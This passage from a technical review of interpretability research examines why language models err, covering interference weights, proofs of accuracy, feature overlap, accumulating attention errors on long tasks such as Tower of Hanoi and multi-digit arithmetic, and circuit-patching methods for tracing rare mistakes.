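On a single prompt, the connection from "IN" to "utions" looks like one of the heuristics in Llama 3's arithmetic, because both respond to a pattern in the input and raise the logits of particular tokens. If either caused an error, analyzing that prompt alone would show a rule that supports the wrong answer.

We can distinguish a heuristic from an interference weight because a heuristic improves predictions on average over the training data, even if it makes the prediction worse on this prompt. Removing an interference weight would not make predictions worse on average.

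This criterion is hard to apply to rare errors because it depends on an average. Turner and colleagues report that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Averaging can also make a harmful connection look negligible. If a connection adds 1 nat of loss on one token in 100 million and has no effect elsewhere, its average harm is 10⁻⁸ nats. Dividing the model's entire advantage over random guessing equally among its virtual weights gives each about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats, which is a similar size. But on the affected token, the extra nat reduces the right token's probability by almost two-thirds, which can easily change the model's answer when the top candidates are close.

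Interference can be noise in the sense used here even though each connection follows a rule. A rule such as "after 'IN', support 'utions'" is short, but a model may have millions of these accidental rules, and nobody has found a shorter description that predicts them all. The toy models suggest testing whether interference causes errors by comparing two networks that differ only in their random initialization. If it does, the networks should often fail on different inputs, whereas a heuristic that the training data reward is more likely to appear in both. The heads whose restored outputs change GPT-2 small's answers on IOI could carry interference or a rewarded heuristic, since nobody has measured whether their signals help on ordinary text.

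### Residue that limits proofs of accuracy

Earlier researchers met the same difficulty when trying to prove how accurate a network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers, so they could not give every number a direction independent of the rest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

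The algorithm uses one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to. If the input contains one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets only about 53% of the attention, so inputs like this leave little room for deviations.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof can rely on the known algorithm, but it also has to allow for everything in the weights that the algorithm leaves out, which it does by assuming the values that would hurt accuracy most. A proof that needed about 4 million times less computation guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs guaranteed at most about 70%, although the models' actual accuracy was unchanged.

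The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns in each matrix from a remainder that looked like random noise. In one model, multiplying the four remainders together gave a matrix whose entries differed by less than 1.85 within any row. A quick estimate from the overall size of each remainder gave a much looser bound of 2,732.

The model divides these scores by about 5.7 before it turns them into attention weights. On that scale, the residue can change the comparison between two numbers by at most 0.33. Neighbouring numbers are typically 1.24 apart, so the residue is too small to reverse their usual order. The quick estimate would allow a change of about 480, so most of the noise evidently cancels out when the matrices are multiplied. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't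 build up, so a short proof has to assume that they might.

A weak guarantee is thus poor evidence that noise causes errors. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position, which the algorithm doesn't use, average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%, which is evidence against noise as the cause. They did not trace the remaining errors to particular weights.

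Later proofs suggest that some of the residue has structure. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a more complete account of networks that learn group operations, which generalise arithmetic such as addition on a clock. This account led to stronger guarantees and shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) treats the interaction between features as an explicit error term in a proof. The proof's guarantees for a whole language model are still too weak to be useful, but the measurements behind them show how much features interact. With a standard set of features, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for an average of only 30% of the combined strength of all features there. Keeping only that feature at each neuron preserved about 10% of the performance that the full set recovered. Much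 of the interaction in this error term is therefore part of how the model normally works.

### From overlapping features to measured mistakes

None of these studies of interference weights or proofs traces a wrong answer to overlapping features. Lu and colleagues come closer by using overlap to predict which questions a model will get wrong. For a set S of relevant directions, they define interference as

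CI = the largest value, over directions i in S, of (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum covers every other direction j in S, and the cosine measures how much two directions overlap. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only cases in which the model could answer both parts separately. They estimated the directions from the separate parts, without running the combined question. When they grouped questions by interference, groups with more of it had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855.

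This correlation doesn't show that overlap causes the errors, because closely related facts may have similar directions and also be harder to combine for another reason. Lu and colleagues ruled out command length and several training statistics as explanations in small transformers trained on artificial commands, but they did not test whether reducing the overlap inside a language model improves its answers.

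*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) provides the missing interventions for a different task. Its transformer was trained on random routes through Manhattan and has to reach a destination by predicting one legal turn at a time. The model represents 4,516 intersections, and 90% of the variation among their directions lies in 244 dimensions. In this space, the average angle between an intersection's direction and that of its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. This is an overlap of about 0.67, slightly more than between French and cooking in the invented example.

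On a test with unusually distant destinations, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues measured how strongly it represented its true position and how much activity other intersections added. They then removed that extra activity, which they call position noise, and measured how far the probability of an illegal move fell:

| What happened before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Reduction after removing position noise |
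|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection became the most active | 25% | 80% |
| The right one stayed most active, but others still promoted illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| The signal for the true position nearly collapsed | 29% | 63% |
| A feature that promotes stopping became active late in a long ride | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were unlucky random draws from the model's output probabilities. Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move also cut the share of rides with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%.

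These errors are a form of imperfect execution. The intersection features belong to the circuit that normally chooses legal moves, and the feature for the wrong intersection promotes moves that would be legal if the taxi were there. The measurements also show that the correct signal weakens before the worst errors. Rai and colleagues did not establish this for parentheses.

Overlap explains some of these failures better than others. When the position signal nearly collapsed, the strongest wrong intersection had an overlap of only 0.08 with the true one, and Beckmann and colleagues treat these cases as going beyond superposition. Overlap can even prevent illegal moves. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so when the model confuses two of them, its next move is usually still legal.

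The test destinations were also much farther away than those in training, typically 32 moves compared with 9. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the goal made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of ordinary rides, and the position signal weakened sharply in those states. The study therefore links interference to measured errors, but mainly on inputs that the training data rarely covered, and in a model trained only on taxi routes.

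More dimensions did not make the model more reliable either. A version with 384 dimensions instead of 1,600 made illegal moves on only 3.3% of rides, although its representations of intersections overlapped about as much. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliably each model uses its map.

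## Accumulated attention errors on long repetitive tasks

The taxi model's position signal weakened late in long rides. Large language models also become less reliable as a task gets longer, even when each step is equally easy. A model that adds two ten-digit numbers correctly may fail on forty-digit ones, although the procedure for each column is the same. Raju and Netrapalli attribute such failures to accumulating attention errors, and from this account they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable parameters.

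### From stray attention to an accuracy curve

The theory covers tasks with one correct output, such as adding numbers or reversing a list. The tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, and each step depends on only a few tokens in the input. To add one column, a model needs two digits and a carry, and should ignore everything else.

Raju and Netrapalli assume that, on a given task, the real model behaves like a copy of their idealised, error-free transformer with slightly wrong weights.

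If the matrices that produce queries and keys are slightly wrong, every token in the input gets a little too much or too little attention, and so adds a small unwanted vector to the head's output. The sum of these vectors grows with the number of tokens, c. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the typical length of the sum grows as √c. If they point the same way, it grows as c. Raju and Netrapalli expect them to line up when a head makes poor use of position, because every 7 in the input then looks alike and contributes the same error. They write the variance of the total error in any one direction as

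v = σ²c^(2α)

where σ sets the size of the individual errors, and α is 1/2 if they are unrelated and 1 if they line up. They choose α = 1.

This growth can't continue forever, because attention weights sum to 1. Once irrelevant tokens have most of the weight, adding more of them changes the output little. The theory therefore works only if the model starts failing before that point.

Raju and Netrapalli assume that the model writes a wrong token whenever the error vector (the model's final vector minus the ideal one) is longer than a threshold, τ. Choosing a token discards smaller errors, so the model writes the same "7" whether its final vector matches the ideal one exactly or only comes close.

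One wrong token spoils the whole answer, so accuracy depends on the largest error vector that occurs while the model writes it. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this vector can stray in q directions, with an independent bell-curve component of mean 0 and variance v in each. They chose the bell curve for simplicity. The probability that the vector stays below the threshold is then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ²

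where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral at its second argument.

The product rc² is the average squared length of the error vector divided by the squared threshold. The noise rate r therefore determines the task length at which errors become common, around c = 1/√r. The number of directions q determines how abruptly accuracy falls. With many directions, the total error is similar in size on every input of the same length, so most inputs cross the threshold at about the same length.

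With q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001. The last column shows what would happen if each step failed independently 0.46% of the time, a rate that gives the same accuracy as q = 2 at length 100.

| Length c | Accuracy with q = 2 | Accuracy with q = 14 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | over 99.9% | 80% |
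| 100 | 63% | 55% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 0.2% | 40% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and can then seem to collapse suddenly, even though the noise grows steadily. With q = 14, accuracy drops from almost 100% to almost zero between lengths 50 and 200. Independent errors, by contrast, lower accuracy from the start.

The paper's main text gives the decay in accuracy on very long tasks as c^(−2αq), but the formula implies c^(−αq). With α = 1 and q = 2, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers accuracy from about 1% to 0.25%, a factor of 4, whereas the stated exponent would give a factor of 16. The expansion in the appendix has the correct exponent, so the mistake should not affect the fits.

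### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and on DeepSeek R1, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model and length. The table lists their fitted values of q, along with 1/√r, the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold. At that length, the formula gives an accuracy between 50% and 70% for any q of at least 1.

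| Task | 1/√r (Flash / DeepSeek / Pro) | q (Flash / DeepSeek / Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 / 66 / 141 | 4.2 / 4.2 / 1.8 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding | 102 / 45 / 132 | 13.9 / 2.8 / 1.0 |
| Choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum | 88 / 51 / 82 | 11.1 / 4.2 / 13.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi moves | 62 / 34 / 115 | 3.2 / 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Addition | 16 / 16 / 30 | 1.5 / 2.3 / 0.2 |
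| Addition by prescribed steps | 24 / 32 / 21 | 3.5 / 3.1 / 0.6 |
| Binary addition | 11 / 15 / 14 | 9.5 / 5.2 / 8.1 |
| Multiplication by 7,869 | 7 / 8 / 11 | 2.5 / 5.5 / 4.8 |

In most of the 24 combinations, the curve follows the measured accuracy closely. Raju and Netrapalli report that assuming independent errors for each output token fits the data poorly. Some deviations from the curve are systematic. For example, Flash reverses short lists less accurately than the formula predicts. Accumulated noise should be negligible on short lists, so those extra errors may have another cause.

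The fitted values of q are less convincing than the curves. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. This is plausible for repeated multiplication and addition, where every intermediate result lies between −9 and 9. But a binary sum contains only 0s and 1s, so each digit has only one wrong value, yet q is between 5.2 and 9.5. In the task with non-adjacent numbers, the answer consists only of 1s and 2s, and q reaches 13.6. The models write other tokens while they reason, so they may have more ways to go wrong than the answer suggests, but q does not simply count the possible wrong answers.

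This also weakens the case for α = 1. Across all tasks and models, α = 1/2 fits the data as well as α = 1 on average, and α = 0.74 fits very slightly better. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q that they can interpret. If that interpretation is doubtful, the data don't show whether attention errors reinforce one another or partly cancel.

### Erratic addition and a better prompt

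The formula fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varies erratically with the length of the numbers. The fitted q is 0.24, which makes no sense as a number of directions. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths, in which case no single set of slightly wrong weights can describe it.

To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and spells out every step: split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and reassemble the result. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the curve. This supports their explanation, although q was still only 0.56 and they inferred the switching from accuracy alone. Sun and colleagues' similar finding in Gemma 2 2B makes switching more plausible. If Pro does switch, some of its errors may come from competition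 between procedures rather than imprecise attention.

The theory also led to the polynomial prompt for multiplication, which labels each digit by its place, so 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Flash was more accurate with this prompt than Pro was with the ordinary one. The fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, so errors become common at about 16 digits instead of about 7.

If the model confuses digits in different places, as the theory suggests, labels should help. But the new prompt also organised the calculation differently and told the model to check its conversions carefully. A prompt with the same steps and the same instruction to check, but no labels, would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

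### Memorised pieces or noisy execution

Earlier researchers took such failures as evidence that the models had not learned a general procedure. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones.

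They then broke each calculation into a graph of steps. The partial calculations a problem needed had appeared more often in the training data when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match memorised pieces of calculations. This would mean that, as with the bag of heuristics in Llama 3, no main circuit carries out the whole algorithm. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in their written steps. If the models were executing the written procedure with slight noise, wrong steps would rarely lead to right answers.

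Dziri and colleagues also prove that if each step fails with probability ε, and a wrong intermediate result leads back to the right answer with probability at most ρ, then accuracy falls exponentially towards a level of at most ρ/(ρ + ε). A separate proof covers calculations that apply the same operation many times in parallel, and it assumes that the errors are independent.

Raju and Netrapalli reply that newer models handle long chains of operations with the accuracy their formula predicts, and that writing out intermediate steps increases what a transformer can compute. Dziri and colleagues say that transformers can express all the tasks they analysed, and question whether trained models are likely to solve them, though Raju and Netrapalli describe them as arguing that transformers lack the expressive power. So the two papers disagree about what the models learned and how accuracy declines.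 The long stretch of near-perfect accuracy in the newer models is evidence against independent errors, but it does not show that GPT-3 or GPT-4 had learned to multiply in 2023.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent, but for a different reason. It proposes that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text, so accuracy falls more slowly than exponentially. This may be true of ordinary prose, but in a long sum any wrong digit makes the answer wrong, so the number of key tokens should grow in proportion to the length.

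### The collapse on puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which requires 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which requires 255, and its accuracy was close to zero with still more disks. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

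Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of the task without changing the puzzle. They always used ten disks, labelled them at random to rule out memorised solutions, gave the model a rule for every move and asked for only the first c moves. Accuracy still fell as c increased, along the curve their formula predicts. Supplying the procedure would not be expected to help if the models fail at carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointing out that the models in the original experiment follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong.

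Some of Shojaee and colleagues' results are harder to explain by accumulated noise. Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If noise depended only on how many moves the model had written, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both. Accumulated noise also doesn't explain the shorter reasoning on harder puzzles.

In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude failed the puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Its solutions to River Crossing puzzles stayed valid only until about the fourth move, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

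*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Under the condition it gives, a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across, so the zero scores on larger puzzles are uninformative. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is solvable, so failure on it is still informative. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also attributes failures to limits on how much text a model can write. Such limits probably cannot explain the ten-disk results, because DeepSeek's accuracy fell at around 34 moves.

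### Why the fit does not identify the cause

Raju and Netrapalli measured only whether answers were right. They did not observe attention weights or error vectors, and a competing mechanism could produce the same accuracy curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main circuit always gives the right token a lead of 3 logits over its strongest rival. A head outside the circuit supports the rival by c × z, where z varies from prompt to prompt. If z² follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.0009, the probability of a right answer is

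P(cz < 3) = P(z² < 9/c²) = 1 − e^(−10,000/c²)

This is the earlier example with q = 2 and r = 0.0001, so accuracy is again 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The main circuit works perfectly at every length, and removing the outside head would fix every error. The formula describes a quantity that grows with length and eventually crosses a threshold, and that quantity need not be imprecision in the main circuit's attention.

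Average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs fail. In Wen and colleagues' study of addition, errors clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. Longer numbers contain more such places, so accuracy would fall with length even if attention didn't get worse.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, fit a different formula to similar failures. In their account, the error rate itself rises with every step:

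ε(d) = ε₀ + kd

where d is the number of the step. The probability of completing m steps without an error is then at most

e^(−mε₀ − km(m+1)/2)

Models had to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement into another. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, succeeded 78% of the time when the shortest solution had 10 moves, 34% when it had 30 and less than 10% when it had more than 50. With a constant error rate per move, success would have fallen more slowly, from 78% at 10 moves to 47% at 30 and 29% at 50.

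Guo and colleagues attribute the acceleration to attention spreading out as the reasoning gets longer. They estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in the error rate. They attribute the rest to a drop in attention to the relevant tokens, but they did not measure that drop separately. They also estimated the error rates from the overall accuracy curve, without checking how often a model errs after a series of correct steps. Raju and Netrapalli also attribute errors to attention, but neither group's accuracy measurements test that explanation directly.

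*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long written procedures, offers more evidence against a constant error rate. With a constant rate, the logarithm of accuracy would fall linearly with output length. Most of the models tested did worse on long outputs than this predicts. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed the linear trend on two tasks.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

After one mistake, a model may become more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary in which five-letter words stand for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

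Sinha and colleagues checked each update against the model's own previous total, so a wrong total carried into the next turn did not count as a new mistake. The share of correct updates still fell. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

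Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so their result is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Raju and Netrapalli suggest another reason errors might cluster. If the model computes a wrong key for an early token, that key keeps misdirecting attention for the rest of the answer, so the errors would share a cause without causing one another. An inserted mistake need not come with a faulty key, so this shared cause does not explain Sinha and colleagues' result.

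They suggest that the models continue the pattern of the conversation, so a conversation full of mistakes makes further mistakes likely. If so, a tendency to continue patterns competes with the circuit that adds the numbers. Alternatively, the wrong totals might corrupt that circuit's input. The experiment changed only the text, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Either way, the effect cannot explain why error-free answers become rarer on long tasks. An answer stops being error-free at its first mistake, which no earlier mistake could have influenced, except a slip in the reasoning that the model corrected before answering.

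Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This result covers only mistakes in earlier turns, and a mistake within a single long stretch of reasoning might still lead to others. Reasoning also let models add up far more numbers in a single turn. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 at the same threshold.

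### A million moves, one at a time

If the growing text causes the errors, removing it should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used a separate request for each Tower of Hanoi move, containing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, although each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. This supports the view that accumulated text makes models less accurate. But a fresh request removes both irrelevant tokens and earlier mistakes, so the result doesn't show which of them causes errors.

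Meyerson and colleagues also checked whether errors recur by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, with a little randomness in its choice of tokens. No move went wrong in both runs. The model's shorter responses typically had an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, each run would contain about ten errors, and all of them would recur if the input alone determined them. Chance differences in wording must therefore have determined most of these errors.

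However, some moves were consistently harder than others. With 20 disks, the solution has more than a million moves. If errors were independent, the first two attempts would both be wrong on only one or two of them. Both were wrong on many more when the researchers accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses reduced the repeated errors. The system then collected answers for each move until one led by three votes. It completed the puzzle without a mistake, but one move took 18 rounds of voting.

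Voting fails if the model's most likely answer is consistently the same wrong one, and when each move is a separate request, the model does no later work that could expose the mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which also attributes many long-task failures to execution, breaks the task into smaller parts but lets the model predict a few steps ahead. It combines the overlapping predictions, so the model has enough context to correct an error without reading the entire history.

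## Which tests can tell the explanations apart

Accuracy curves alone cannot show what causes errors on long tasks, and experiments on a network's internals can be just as ambiguous. The results of these experiments depend on which prompts researchers use to find a circuit, how they score it and what they put in place of the rest of the model. Any of these choices can hide the cause of a rare error or make something else look like the cause.

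### How the choice of ablation changes the result

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the published IOI circuit in several reasonable ways and got very different results. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's average margin. The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. It fell when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every token position.

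The score even depended on whether the margins were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the average margins gives a score of 85%, but averaging the two prompts' scores, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Scores for single prompts in the study varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own margin was close to zero. The measure is least useful on errors, where the model's margin is negative. If the model's margin is −0.2 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores −1,000%, although it gives the right answer.

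Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its signal with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros removes information the network depends on.

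An influence that causes errors can stay hidden in the same way. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the outputs of the IOI circuit and the full model using the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions match. The average was 5.15 when the replacement prompt could have any object and place, but 0.59 when it had the same object and place as the original prompt. In the second case, the ablated components still carried information about the object, so the circuit could reproduce an error caused by "bone" without including the heads that read that word.

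### Different circuits for the same function

If a researcher extracts one circuit from correct prompts and another from failed ones, the two will probably differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* why that difference is weak evidence of a separate mechanism. In their task, a model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The rule is always the same, but the words came from one of four bands of training-data frequency or from a mixed control. They drew three sets of words for each of these five conditions and used ACDC to extract a circuit from each set, which gave 15 circuits in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

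The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rarer words were also consistently larger in all but the smallest model.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences do by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. At least 81% transferred in every model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

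Interventions on the full models gave a similar result. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used words from the same frequency band.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits extracted for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

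To compare failed and correct prompts fairly, a researcher would need to extract several circuits from each group and test each circuit on the other group's prompts. If circuits from failed prompts reproduce the model's wrong answers on new failures much better than equally large circuits from correct prompts do, a separate mechanism for failures becomes more plausible.

However, the study doesn't rule out such a mechanism. Depending on the model, it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, whereas GPT-2 small fails on less than 1% of IOI prompts. The circuits' mistakes may also differ. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But the circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence that the circuits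 are equivalent therefore comes mainly from prompts on which they succeed.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. He varied seven settings of the search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the ablation and the score. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. After accounting for overall accuracy, knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

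Many of these circuits were poor, and the smallest were right only about 51% of the time. But the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate, also made mistakes on largely unrelated prompts. Mahale tested only one model and one task. If the result is general, two circuits can explain a model's successes equally well and still suggest different causes for its errors.

### Looking for clusters and splitting the margin

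A sequence of tests can narrow down the cause of a set of errors, such as those GPT-2 small makes on IOI. The easiest is to check whether the errors cluster by some feature of the input. If they cluster on something the algorithm should ignore, such as the object being given, that favours a competing mechanism or corrupted input. Clustering on inputs that are hard for the algorithm, such as pairs of similar names, favours imperfect execution. If the errors don't cluster, that suggests noise, but the researcher may have missed the relevant feature.

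This test needs many errors. At GPT-2 small's error rate of 0.884%, 1,000 prompts contain about nine errors, or roughly one per object if there are eight objects. Collecting 40 errors per object would take about 36,000 prompts.

Clusters can also have more than one explanation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the IOI circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the ten cases where the circuit departed furthest from the model, the object was a kiss or a necklace six times and a basketball four times. These cases contained only six different prompts. In all six, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, while the replacement prompts contain mostly male names. The researchers report further evidence that romantic objects matter, but a gender mismatch between the names in the original and replacement prompts fits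 these ten cases at least as well. Varying the object and the names independently could separate the two explanations.

The next step is to split the margin into contributions from the main circuit and from everything else, then compare these contributions between errors and ordinary successes. A weaker contribution from the circuit on errors favours imperfect execution or corrupted input. An unusually large negative contribution from outside the circuit favours a competing mechanism. Small deficits spread over many components fit a bag of heuristics.

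However, errors are by definition prompts on which the sum is low, so most contributions will look worse than usual even if nothing special has happened. If the contributions vary together like bell curves, a component's expected share of the shortfall is

share = Cov(c, m) / Var(m)

where c is the component's contribution, m is the margin, and the covariance and variance are across all prompts. In IOI, an average margin of 3.55 and a standard deviation of about 1.45 imply an average margin of about −0.5 on errors, a shortfall of about 4 logits. If the main circuit's share is 70%, its contribution should be about 2.8 logits below average on errors, with the other 1.2 coming from elsewhere. Errors that match these figures are probably the unlucky tail of ordinary variation. A head outside the circuit that opposes the right answer much more than its share predicts is a better candidate for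 a rival.

Splitting the margin by component attributes each effect to the component that wrote it, but the problem may have begun elsewhere. If the S-Inhibition Heads direct the Name Movers to "Courtney", for example, the error appears to come from the Name Movers, so finding its origin requires interventions.

### Restoring the circuit and removing the rival

To test the main circuit, one can run the model on a failed prompt while replacing the circuit's internal values with those from a matched prompt that the model gets right. In IOI, the matched prompt should have the same names in the same places and differ only in a detail such as the object, so that the inserted values still indicate the right name. As in the invented example with a margin of −0.2, full recovery means the fault lies in the circuit or its input, while little or no recovery favours a competing mechanism. Restoring only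 the circuit's input signals then distinguishes misleading input from imperfect execution.

Patching can change an answer without supplying the relevant information, though. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. The models' preference usually changed from "Scar" to "Simba", and patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. But values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's margin, typically by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was disruption unrelated to Simba.

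Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 13 of the 15 groups where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, he found two sets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. This was true of only 4 of the 13 groups with larger margins. He chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the concern that almost any disturbance can repair a narrow error.

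Reversing the experiment gives stronger evidence. Inserting the circuit's values from a prompt the model gets wrong into one it gets right, with everything else unchanged, should produce the error. A small accidental disturbance is unlikely to do the same if the correct answer leads by an ordinary margin of about 3.5 logits.

To test a suspected rival, one can restore its usual output on the failed prompt and check whether the circuit's internal values change as well. If they do, the component may have caused the error by feeding the circuit misleading information, not by outweighing it. Restoring the circuit and the outside component both separately and together helps to tell these cases apart, as in this invented example:

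| What is restored on the failed prompt | Margin if there are two separate causes | Margin if the outside component acts only through the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The circuit's values | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| The outside component | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the two causes are separate, the gains of 1.0 and 1.2 from repairing each one add up to 2.2. If the outside component acts only through the circuit, either repair alone gains 2.2, and doing both gains no more. Real effects rarely add up exactly. In the experiment on two-step questions, combinations of neurons typically had about 80% of the sum of their individual effects.

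Deleting the competing mechanism is less informative than restoring its usual output. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the margin fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but the experiment gave no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular city.

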